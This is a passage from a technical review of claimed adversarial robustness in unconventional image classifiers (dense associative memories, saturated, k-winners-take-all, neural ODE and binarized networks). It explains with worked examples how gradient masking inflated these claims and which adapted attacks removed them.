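At small n, most memories voted for three to five different digits and looked like fragments of strokes, which Krotov and Hopfield called features. At n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of them, which they called prototypes, and more than 40% voted for only one class. On more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, no other memory contributed 90% as much as the strongest one.

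### The 2017 experiments

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained four of these networks on MNIST, with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30. Their error rates on clean test images were 1.51%, 1.44%, 1.61% and 1.80%, so accuracy fell only slightly at large n. They claimed that networks with large n come closer to human perception of digits in three respects.

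Krotov and Hopfield began with meaningless images that a network confidently labels as digits. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient of the training objective for each of the ten classes until the image stopped changing. The results were speckle at n = 2 and 3, and recognizable digits at n = 20 and 30. They then made 1,000 such images on each network and tested them on the other three. The n = 2 network had an average confidence of 98.5% in its own speckle, but the n = 20 and n = 30 networks had about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. This is good evidence that the large-n networks do not mistake that kind of speckle for digits. However, the speckle is far from any digit, while an adversarial example starts from a real one.

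Krotov and Hopfield next examined the boundary between classes by changing each test image along the gradient toward the network's second choice of label until the first and second choices tied. At n = 2 and 3, the resulting image looked like the original with some speckle. At n = 30, it looked like two digits morphed together, or like the original with a faint "ghost" of the other digit. If that held everywhere, a large-n network would make few errors that a person would call errors. The evidence is three sample images per network, which they judged by eye. They did not measure the size of the changes or other people's reactions.

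In the last experiment, a transfer attack, Krotov and Hopfield used the 10,000 test images to make an adversarial set on each of the four networks, with every image one step past the decision boundary. They then tested all four networks on each set. The n = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the images made on the networks with small n, but images made on the n = 30 network often fooled the n = 2 and n = 3 networks. Krotov and Hopfield did not count this as a weakness because such images look ambiguous.

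The 97% figure is the study's strongest result, but it comes from a weak attack. An image one step past the decision boundary barely fools the network it was built on. A stronger transfer attack would use the full perturbation budget, 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, to push the image far into the wrong class. Even if that attack failed, the n = 30 network could still have adversarial examples of its own.

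### The missing white-box test

Krotov and Hopfield found adversarial examples for nearly every image, and each network, including the one with n = 30, misclassified about 99% of the images made using it. The procedure guarantees this, because it has no perturbation budget and continues until the label changes. It is still unknown how much the n = 30 images had to change. Recording the largest pixel change for each image would have given a first estimate of robust accuracy at any budget. No later study seems to have run a white-box attack with a fixed budget on a large-n network. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* called the robustness claims for these memories "not empirically supported", which is fair for white-box attacks but too harsh on the transfer result.

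There is also reason to doubt that a large n helps by itself. Two memories that vote for different digits tie when their overlaps with the input are equal, whatever the value of n. Suppose the overlaps are again 0.9 and 0.7, and the memories consist of +1s and −1s and differ in a fifth of their entries. An attacker can close the gap by changing only the pixels where the memories differ, each by 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which is within the MNIST budget. Any gain has to come from the memories that training produces at large n, for example if prototypes of different digits lie further apart than features do.

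The power n does affect how easily an attacker finds the tie. In the equivalent network, a memory's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its overlap raised to the power n − 2. At n = 2 both memories in the example contribute equally. At n = 30 the second memory's contribution is about 1,100 times smaller, so the gradient points away from the nearest prototype and contains almost no information about which wrong prototype is closest. An attack that follows this gradient may take a long detour, so the boundary images of 2017 may overstate the distance to the boundary. If the attacker instead compares the logarithms of the evidence for the two classes, the power becomes a constant factor and both memories again contribute similar amounts.

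The training objective could also stall a standard attack that tries to increase it on a well-classified image. The objective raises the error of each output to the power 2m, and in the 2016 experiments values of m around 30 worked best for the steepest networks. If an output is within 0.5 of its target, the gradient of its error is then at most about 10^−16. Krotov and Hopfield rescaled each step to a fixed length, which avoids the problem unless the gradient rounds to zero.

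Large powers can also produce numbers too big for the computer to represent. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Improved Robustness and Hyperparameter Selection in the Dense Associative Memory*, give the example of an overlap of 10,000 at n = 30, which produces 10^120, while single precision stops at about 10^38. They divided the overlap by N before raising it to the power, and proved that recall stays the same. "Robustness" in their title means stable training, and they ran no attacks. But an evaluator who attacked the original formula in single precision could get unusable gradients and mistake the attack's failure for adversarial robustness.

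Krotov and Hopfield suggested using a large-n network as a guard beside a more accurate conventional network, which would ignore any input that the guard did not recognize. But their own transfer results show that images made on the n = 30 network fool both networks, so an attacker who knows about the guard would make the images there. The guard then protects only if all such images look ambiguous to people, a claim that rests on a few samples.

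They also found that conventional networks with steeper activations (higher rectified polynomials in place of ReLUs) resisted attacks better than ReLU networks but worse than the dense memories. Dehghani similarly warns that the result for dense memories does not mean other networks with steep activations are robust.

### Theory and corrupted memories

Later work has mostly tried to explain the 2017 result instead of testing it. Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, studied a "student" network that tries to recover a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s from noisy examples, which a "teacher" network generates. The attacker takes a copy of the hidden pattern and overwrites a share ε of its entries with the entries of one example. The student still recovers the pattern as long as

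ε < a^(1/(n−1)) / (1 + a^(1/(n−1)))

where n is the student's interaction power, and a grows with the number of examples and depends on the teacher's noise. At n = 4, a = 1 gives a limit of one half and a = 8 gives two thirds. Simulations with 1,024 neurons agreed well with the formula. Random changes were far less harmful than changes copied from an example.

This formula covers the feature regime, in which each example is only a weak clue to the hidden pattern. In the prototype regime the examples are close copies of the pattern, so an attacker who pushes the student toward one of them causes no error. Thériault and Tantari suggest this is why Krotov and Hopfield's large-n networks were robust. The mechanism is plausible, but they take the robustness as given. Their model also has only one hidden pattern, so it cannot represent an attack that pushes toward the prototypes of a wrong class.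 Such a push could be small in digit recognition, where a 4 and a 9 can share most of their pixels.

*Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) showed that prototypes also form in the classical network, where n = 2. When the network stores many similar patterns, a state it never learned can become stable and represent the whole group. Starting states near this prototype settle into it, and this attraction strengthens with the number of examples and how well they agree. The result describes which states the network settles into, and is little evidence of which digit it would read in an altered image.

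The same distinction matters for the guarantees that Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, published in April 2026. Earlier theory mostly assumed infinitely many neurons and random patterns. Gaikwad instead considers a network of N neurons that stores K sufficiently distinct patterns, and an adversary who flips a share ρ of the neurons before each round of updates. The main theorem promises recall if

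ρ < ½ (1/n − 2(n−1)K/N^(n−1))

For n = 3, N = 500 and K = 5,000, the theorem's limit is 0.127. In Gaikwad's experiment with these values, recall failed half the time at 0.10, so either the theorem's assumptions do not hold there or its limit is too high. The proof in the appendix gives a stricter limit, about 0.05 for the experiment's starting overlap of 0.6, and the result is consistent with that.

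Even a correct bound of this kind would not cover adversarial images. Gaikwad's adversary flips some entries and leaves the rest unchanged, while an ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel slightly. The task is also different, because success means recovering a particular stored pattern and there are no class labels. In the image tests, with MNIST digits reduced to two values per pixel, recall was perfect even for 1,000 stored images with 45% of the entries flipped. But the reduced images were nearly identical, with an average overlap of 0.998, and a run counted as successful if 95% of the neurons matched, so recalling the wrong digit would usually have counted as a success. On CIFAR-10 images, which differed more, recall fell to 17% with 200 stored images and 10% of the entries flipped.

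### Modern Hopfield networks

Ramsauer and colleagues brought these memories into deep learning in 2021 with the modern Hopfield network, whose states are lists of ordinary numbers instead of signs. It replaces the power with an exponential, and its update is

x ← Σₖ wₖ ξₖ, where wₖ = exp(β ξₖ·x) / Σⱼ exp(β ξⱼ·x)

The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, and β has the same role as n. If two patterns have overlaps of 0.9 and 0.7, the first gets about 7 times the weight of the second at β = 10 and about 22,000 times at β = 50. *CLOOB* (2021), which used these networks to train a model on images and text, notes that a single update is enough to retrieve a pattern. It also notes that the formula is the same as that of attention, which transformers, the networks behind current language models, use to combine information from different parts of their input.

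A high β can mislead an attacker much as a high n can. With two memories, the gradient of the first weight is β w₁w₂(ξ₁ − ξ₂). At β = 50, this gradient is about 5,500 times smaller at the example input than where the two weights are equal, but it still points in the right direction, so an attack that uses only its sign can follow it. At β = 1,000, the second weight is about e^−200, the same value that stopped PGD on the Max-Mahalanobis network.

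The theory of modern Hopfield networks covers how many patterns they can store and how accurately they retrieve them, and direct attacks with a fixed budget seem to be missing here too. According to Dehghani, these networks match attention only for a single step in which the stored patterns serve as both keys (what the input is compared with) and values (what the step returns). A transformer normally learns separate keys and values, and passes its input through a stack of different layers instead of repeating one update until the state settles. So even a proven robustness result for associative memories would not carry over to transformers.

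## Saturating, winner-take-all and continuous-depth networks, 2017 to 2021

The linearity hypothesis also led researchers to look for ideas in the brain. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) pointed out that biological neurons do not compute the very long weighted sums that seem to make artificial networks easy to fool. In dendrites, the branched fibres that receive a neuron's inputs, voltages add up linearly over only about 10 to 100 inputs. Ion channels along the branches act like switches and break up longer sums. Much of the dendritic tree is therefore far below or far above its threshold, where a small change in the input has almost no effect.

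### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli imitated this by training artificial units to stay in the flat parts of their activation functions, a state called saturation. A sigmoid unit turns its total input h into σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^−h), which is steep near h = 0 and almost flat far from it. They added a penalty to the training loss for every unit in every layer. The penalty was the slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), for sigmoid units and max(0, h) for ReLU units, which are flat only below zero. They had to raise the weight of the penalty gradually from zero for training to work.

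A saturated convolutional network kept 98.45% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM at ε = 0.25, with no adversarial training. The same architecture kept 5.62% with standard training and 83.83% with adversarial training. All three networks had about 99.3% accuracy on clean images. Saturated networks without convolutions kept over 94%.

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried targeted attacks with many steps and no limit on the size of the perturbation. Some of these, such as turning a 3 into a 7, failed on a saturated network even after 30 million steps. They counted this as evidence of robustness, but the failure of an attack with no size limit is one of the five signs of gradient masking. In another experiment, they blended a 3 into a 7 along a straight line in pixel space, and the network's classification changed abruptly along the way, so the images that the attack failed to find did exist.

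Their other explanation did not depend on gradients. Most weights in the saturated networks were close to zero and a few were very large. For a linear classifier with two perpendicular weight vectors w₁ and w₂, an image equal to w₁ changes class only if

ε > ‖w₁‖² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences. A few large weights make this sum small, so the attacker needs a larger ε. When they drew the weights from a saturated network's distribution, the required perturbation, relative to the average size of the input values, rose by as much as 300%. The calculation uses the weight vector itself as the image, however, so the image also consists of a few very large values. It shows little about real digits.

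Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated three-layer networks and examined the gradients. More than 98% of the gradient values in the sigmoid network were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. The zeros come from rounding. At h = 20, σ(h) is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1, so the computed slope is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. For 97.9% of the images, every gradient value was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

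Brendel and Bethge fixed this by multiplying the input of each sigmoid by a small constant while computing the gradient. With a constant of 0.2, the unit in the example receives 4 instead of 20. Its output is still high, at 0.98, but its slope is now about 0.018, which the computer can represent. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient value, so the softened network only has to get the signs right. They then tested the resulting images on the original saturated network. In the ReLU network, the rounding problem was in the final probabilities, so they scaled down the last layer instead.

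| Accuracy on MNIST (%) | Clean | Plain FGSM | FGSM with stabilized gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sigmoid network | 98.0 | 2.5 | – |
| Saturated sigmoid network | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 98.7 | 0.2 | – |
| Saturated ReLU network | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

The sigmoid network kept no advantage over its ordinary counterpart. The ReLU network kept an advantage of about eight points, but this was against a single-step attack, and more steps would probably have removed it. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain the attack would work on the original networks, and they did not rebuild the convolutional network. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the claim and the comment and mentions no reply.

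### Keeping only the k largest values

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately tried to destroy the gradient, which Nayebi and Ganguli had hidden by accident. They accepted that adversarial examples would always exist and tried to make them hard to find. Their activation function, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. In their most robust networks, k was a tenth of the layer's size.

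Suppose a k-winners-take-all layer with k = 2 receives the values (0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.10), and the next layer computes a score with weights (1, 2, −2, 1). The first layer keeps only the two largest values, so the score is 0.90 + 2 × 0.52 = 1.94. If a tiny change to the image lowers the second value by 0.02 and raises the third by 0.02, the layer keeps the third value instead of the second, and the score falls to 0.90 − 2 × 0.52 = −0.14. A ReLU layer would keep all four values, and its score would fall only from 1.04 to 0.96.

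Nearly all of the drop happens when the two values tie at 0.51. The score then changes by the difference between the two weights times the tied value, (−2 − 2) × 0.51 = −2.04. Before the tie, the third value does not affect the score, so the jump cannot be predicted from the gradient. Xiao and colleagues proved that in wide layers even small changes to the input alter the set of winners. They also argued that BPDA would fail, because it would need a smooth substitute in every layer and the substitutes' errors would accumulate.

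They tested k-WTA on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, and took robust accuracy as the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks. k-WTA raised robust accuracy from 0% to 13.1% without adversarial training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with it. In the adversarially trained networks, it also lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 78.9%.

As evidence against gradient masking, Xiao and colleagues reported that white-box attacks did more damage than transfer attacks, even those from a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues replied that separately trained copies can differ greatly internally and that transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that Xiao and colleagues' transfer attack was not adaptive and that the attacker had neither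 the full training set nor query access to the network.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, where the original tests had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the true class's lead over the other classes along a random direction. The lead alternated between roughly constant stretches and sudden jumps, all within changes of 0.1% to the input, so a gradient describes only a small region around the current input.

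The attack targeted the average loss in a region around the image. At each of 100 steps, it estimated the average gradient from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. This applies the idea behind EOT to a deterministic network.

Averaging the score over noisy copies turns its jumps into slopes. In the example above, suppose that random noise lowers the second value and raises the third by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The values tie when each moves by 0.01, so about 37% of the noisy copies are already past the tie. If the attacker moves both values 0.01 closer, that share rises to 50% and the average score falls by about 0.29, while the score without noise falls by only 0.02. An attacker has to compare the loss at different copies to detect this slope, because the gradient at any single copy misses the jumps. Tramèr and colleagues describe this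 use of finite differences when they motivate the attack, although the formula they print averages gradients.

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the network with standard training and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. k-WTA had thus cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, which Xiao and colleagues had measured at 43.6% in the ReLU network. The likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to resist only the examples that the training attack finds, and the jumps had disrupted that attack too.

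### Neural ordinary differential equations

A residual network, the usual design for image recognition, computes each layer by adding a correction to its input: zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + f(zₖ). This has the same form as one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. Chen and colleagues took the comparison literally in 2018 and replaced a stack of layers with an equation,

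dz/dt = f(z, t)

Neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs, are networks with no fixed number of layers. A numerical solver computes the output z(T) from the features z(0).

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, expected these networks to resist perturbations because two solutions of the same equation that start at different points never meet. If the features are a single number, the path of a slightly altered input therefore stays between the paths on either side of it.

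This argument is weak, because paths can spread apart without crossing. Under dz/dt = 5z, the starting points 0.10 and 0.11 lead to 14.8 and 16.3 at time 1, and the gap has grown 148-fold. In more than one dimension, paths can also pass around each other, so neighbours trap nothing. The useful limit is Grönwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues also cite:

‖z₁(T) − z₂(T)‖ ≤ e^(LT) ‖z₁(0) − z₂(0)‖

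Here L is the Lipschitz constant of f. A small L would keep perturbations small, but Yan and colleagues found it very difficult to limit L directly. Instead they removed the dependence on t and penalized any movement of the features between time T and time 2T, so that outputs would settle. The bound behind this penalty covers only altered inputs that lie on the original input's path, and an attacker has no reason to choose such an input.

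Their experiments compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks of about the same size, after training on clean and noisy images. The figures count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. On MNIST, under PGD at ε = 0.3, the neural ODE still classified 13.0% of these images correctly and the convolutional network 0.0%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures at ε = 5/255 were 27.2% and 14.0%. On ten ImageNet classes they were 12.3% and 11.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. The penalty raised the neural ODE's figures by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points in these three tests.

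Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) got much larger gains from a more stable equation, but traced most of its apparent robustness to gradient masking in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. Their equation has two sets of features, x and z. x enters the equation for z through the weights W, and z enters the equation for x through −Wᵀ. Without the activation function, this system only rotates the combined features, so a perturbation keeps its length however long the solver runs, but it still reaches the classifier. For the full system, they stated a theorem that sufficiently similar inputs stay similar at all times. The theorem gives no size for "sufficiently similar", so it guarantees nothing at 8/255.

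On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, they compared a network made entirely of these blocks (SONet), a ten-layer residual network with one such block as its first layer (SOBlock), and an ordinary ten-layer residual network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. SONet and SOBlock had no adversarial training.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA |
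|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

Under PGD, SOBlock seemed to beat adversarial training by a wide margin without losing clean accuracy. It also beat SONet. Stability is a poor explanation for this result, because every layer of SOBlock after the first is conventional and can amplify a perturbation.

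With a larger base network for SOBlock, Huang and colleagues then changed only the solver. With a fixed step size, both SOBlock and a standard neural ODE had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With DOPRI5, which adapts its step size, SOBlock had 71.20% accuracy and the neural ODE had 42.69%. Two other adaptive solvers gave SOBlock similar results.

An adaptive solver computes each step at two levels of accuracy and uses the difference as an error estimate. It accepts the step if the estimate is within the permitted error and otherwise tries a shorter one. If a tiny change to the image raises the estimate from 0.99 to 1.01 times the permitted error, the solver rejects the step and tries one about 10% shorter, so the output jumps slightly. Step lengths also shift with the input when no step is rejected. During a 1,000-iteration PGD attack on a standard neural ODE, the solver's intermediate time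 point moved from 0.262 to 0.244 when the permitted error was 0.1, but only from 0.097 to 0.094 when it was 0.001. With DOPRI5, the looser setting of 0.1 also gave higher accuracy under PGD, though the other adaptive solvers showed no such steady trend.

The last two columns of the table support the diagnosis of masking. The Carlini-Wagner attack, whose loss is based on the gaps between scores, left SOBlock with 0% accuracy. SPSA, which uses no gradients, left it with 11.68%, but SPSA was a weak attack here. It did much less damage than PGD to the TRADES network. Only SONet kept any robustness, at most 11.20%, and a smaller SONet had 0%. But the Carlini-Wagner attack also computes its gradients through the adaptive solver, so the solver cannot have made them useless. The masking seems to have needed both the solver and PGD's cross-entropy loss. A more direct test would run the real solver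 forward and hold the steps fixed when computing the gradient, as BPDA does.

This explanation doesn't cover the smaller gains that Yan and colleagues got using Euler's method with a fixed step of 0.1. Those gains, on MNIST and SVHN, may be real, but they were tested only against FGSM and PGD. *Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Modelling in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Anumasa and Srijith, 2021) still found neural ODEs more robust than residual networks, though far from robust enough for many uses, and found that the choice of numerical method mattered. Later papers have not settled the debate. *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) lists non-crossing paths and gradient masking as rival explanations, while *Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) again describes the robustness as natural. Purohit increased it by limiting the constant L in Grönwall's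 inequality, which is a better target than non-crossing paths.

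## Binarized networks, 2017 to 2023

In a fully binarized network, the weights and the activations (the values that units pass to the next layer) are all −1 or +1, so the output changes only in jumps. Courbariaux and colleagues developed such networks in 2016 to save memory and power on small devices. A one-bit weight takes 1/32 of the memory of an ordinary 32-bit weight, and the processor can replace multiplications with simple bit operations. The networks were not designed for robustness, but anyone who believed the linearity hypothesis had an obvious reason to expect it from a network this far from linear.

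### Training through the sign function

A binarized unit multiplies each input by −1 or +1, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. This sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the network directly.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. It keeps the sign function on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it uses the derivative of a clipped identity:

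g(a) = a if −1 ≤ a ≤ 1, and sign(a) otherwise

This derivative is 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. A unit with a total input of 0.4 outputs 1 and passes its gradient back unchanged, while a unit with a total input of 3 passes back a gradient of 0. Training keeps a full-precision copy of each weight, uses the copy's sign on the forward pass and applies updates to the copy. If the copy is 0.03 and an update subtracts 0.05, the copy becomes −0.02 and the weight flips from +1 to −1.

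The straight-through estimator used to train binarized networks works like backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), so anyone who can train such a network already has an approximate gradient for attacking it. Some networks binarize only their weights and keep ReLU activations. After training, such a network behaves like any other ReLU network, so its gradient with respect to the input is exact and the sign function cannot be the reason a gradient attack fails.

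### The 2017 study

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, expected binarized networks to be robust because they seemed more nonlinear than ordinary ones and because a network that is hard to train with gradients might also be hard to attack with them. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a full-precision first layer and binarized hidden layers. A second version multiplied the hidden activations by a small learned number, on the order of 0.01, because sums of ±1 weights are much larger than the sums in an ordinary network.

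The table gives their MNIST results for the largest networks, without adversarial training. For the last column, the attacker ran FGSM on a small substitute network and transferred the images.

| Accuracy on MNIST (%) | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Transferred FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9 | 74 | 17 | 73 |
| Binarized | 97.7 | 89 | 78 | 39 |
| Binarized and scaled | 98.8 | 73 | 16 | 54 |

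The plain binarized network looks far more robust than the full-precision network under white-box FGSM, but the scaled network, which is also binary, was no more accurate than the full-precision one. The plain network also lost more accuracy to the transfer attack than to the white-box attack with the same budget, which is a sign of gradient masking. Its lowest accuracy, 39%, is still above 17%, but both attacks took only one step.

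Galloway and colleagues then ran a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. After 100 iterations, the best full-precision network kept 1.8% accuracy and nearly all the others had none. The largest plain binarized network kept 22% after 100 iterations and 19% after 1,000. Because the attack has no fixed perturbation budget, the remaining 19% is another sign of gradient masking.

A variant with random weights had the highest figures. Its third convolutional layer drew new weights on every forward pass, and the chance that a weight was +1 depended on its full-precision copy. If the copy was 0.2, for instance, the chance was 60%. The smallest such network was 92% accurate on clean images and 71% accurate after 100 iterations of the attack. Galloway and colleagues attributed the robustness to the attacker facing a different network at every step. They did not try expectation over transformation (EOT),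 but 1,000 iterations lowered accuracy to 38%.

The only CIFAR-10 attack reported was transferred FGSM at ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the usual budget. Under this attack, the full-precision networks had 22 to 23% accuracy and the scaled binarized ones 20 to 21%. With adversarial training, the binarized networks did better, at 24 to 28% against 17 to 22% for the full-precision ones. Since no network had more than about 65% accuracy on clean images, these gaps are weak evidence for or against a robustness benefit from binarization.

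Galloway and colleagues suspected that the plain networks had two kinds of gradient masking, one from very large outputs and the other from discontinuous gradients. Later work supported the first suspicion much more clearly than the second.

### Why large outputs stop an attack

In the smallest networks, the final scores of the plain binarized version were about four times as large as those of the other two. The softmax function turns these scores zᵢ into probabilities pᵢ, each proportional to e^(zᵢ). For an image of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, as Croce and Hein write it, is

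−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. As in the Max-Mahalanobis network, the probability of a wrong class can be so small that it rounds to zero. In single precision this happens to anything below about 7 × 10^−46, which corresponds to a lead of about 104 for the correct class. The factor 1 − p_y rounds to zero much earlier, at a lead of about 17. Beyond 104 every term is therefore exactly zero, and FGSM leaves the image as it was. PGD moves no further than its random starting point.

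If an ordinary network gives three classes the scores 37.5, 7.5 and 2.5, the top score leads by 30 and some gradient remains. A network with scores four times as large, 150, 30 and 10, makes the same decision on the same image, but its gradient is zero. Dividing the large scores by 100 gives 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes the probabilities 65%, 19% and 16% and the gradient usable again. The division changes no prediction, so any adversarial example found this way also fools the network with its original scores.

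The same thing had happened with defensive distillation, which trains a network with its scores divided by a constant T and then removes the division at test time. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the scores of an MNIST network and found that their absolute values added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with T = 100. They divided the scores by T again, made two smaller changes to an existing attack, and made the network assign 96.4% of the images to a chosen wrong class by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Galloway and colleagues had added the learned scale because of this result.

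### Rescaled attacks

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2022, first circulated in 2020), Gupta and Ajanthan tested much larger networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They binarized every layer, with only the weights binary in some networks and both weights and activations binary in others. Several networks kept substantial accuracy under ordinary PGD at 8/255, even with 20 random restarts.

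They then checked for gradient masking. Adding PGD steps did not make the attack more successful, and adversarial examples transferred from a full-precision network did more damage than the white-box attack. Raising the perturbation budget showed no sign of masking, which they attributed to PGD's random start, since it grows with the budget and can cause errors without any gradient. Because the networks contained no randomness and could be trained from scratch, they concluded that the gradients were vanishing.

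Their fix multiplies all scores by a constant β before the softmax. The gradient with respect to the image is then

β (p(β) − y) J

where p(β) lists the new probabilities, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels. A large β makes p(β) equal to y, so the bracket vanishes. A β near zero makes the whole product vanish.

Gupta and Ajanthan chose β in two ways. The first sets it to the reciprocal of the average factor by which the network stretches small changes to the input, measured on 100 test images, and lowers it further where the correct class would still have a probability above 0.99. With ten classes and a gap of 140 between the highest and lowest scores, staying within that limit requires a β below about 0.05. The second tries 100 values for each image and keeps the one at which the gradient responds most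 strongly to a small change in the pixels. The table shows results for the first method, and the second gave nearly the same results.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (%) | Clean | PGD | Square attack | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 21.45 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 1.98 | 0.00 |
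| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 16.67 | 0.01 |

The last row is the most striking, since a network that seemed to keep 78% accuracy had essentially none. The rows for binary weights confirm that scale was the problem, because these networks have exact input gradients. The other two rows bear on Galloway and colleagues' second suspicion, because the attacker's gradient had to pass through a substitute for the sign function. Attacks using that gradient still fooled the network on nearly every image.

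However, rescaling can also weaken the attack. On an adversarially trained full-precision network, PGD left 61.27% accuracy with a fixed β of 0.1, compared with 48.73% without rescaling. This is probably because nearly equal probabilities make the attack push toward all the wrong classes at once instead of the closest one. With β chosen by the first method, PGD left 47.17% accuracy. Networks with binary weights, adversarially trained in the same way, kept between 39% and 42%, so binarization reduced robustness.

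Binarized networks for ImageNet usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors to the others. Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in such networks, and ordinary PGD attacks succeeded completely. This is consistent with Galloway and colleagues' result for their scaled networks.

### Attacks that avoid gradients

Before rescaled attacks were available, several groups tried attacks that did not use the gradient. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, compared gradient attacks (FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner) with two query attacks (SPSA and ZOO). BIM in the table below is PGD without the random start. FGSM, BIM and SPSA changed each pixel by at most about 0.03, while Carlini-Wagner and ZOO had no fixed limit on the size of the change.

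| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary weights | 88 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary weights and activations | 79 | 66 | 66 | 11 | 16 | 56 |

SPSA did far more damage than BIM to the fully binarized network, which again points to masking. ZOO failed for a different reason. It estimates the gradient by moving one pixel up and down by a tiny amount and comparing the outputs. The difference is exactly zero if no unit crosses its threshold, and the estimate becomes very large if one does. For example, a jump of 0.1 in the output divided by a total movement of 0.0002 gives a slope of 500. SPSA moves all the pixels at once, which makes it better suited to a function full of jumps.

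Bernhard and colleagues attributed the masking to binary activations, but part of it may have come from the loss. The two attacks that worked best on the fully binarized network, Carlini-Wagner and SPSA, use a loss based on the gap between scores, while FGSM and BIM use the cross-entropy, which large scores can flatten. Unlike Gupta and Ajanthan, Bernhard and colleagues saw no apparent robustness in networks with binary weights alone. They left the first and last layers in full precision, which probably kept the outputs smaller.

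*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, by Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), treated the discreteness as an advantage for the attacker. A fully binarized network is a set of yes-or-no choices linked by sums, so a solver for integer programs can in principle find the best perturbation exactly. In practice this works only for very small networks. At ε = 0.01, the solver needed 27 seconds per image on average for two hidden layers of 100 units and 777 seconds for two layers of 200. At larger budgets most runs hit the 30-minute limit. (Solvers can also prove that no adversarial example exists, which is a separate line of work.)

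Their faster method, IProp, starts at the output and works backward one layer at a time. Suppose the last hidden layer has four units, with weights (1, 1, −1, 1) into the attacker's target class and (−1, 1, 1, −1) into the class the network currently predicts. The target's lead over the predicted class is the sum of the activations multiplied by the weight differences (2, 0, −2, 2). This lead is largest when the first, third and fourth activations are +1, −1 and +1, and the second has no effect. If the current activations are (−1, 1, 1, 1), the lead is −2 + 0 − 2 + 2 = −2. Flipping only the first unit raises it to +2, which puts the target class ahead and changes the prediction.

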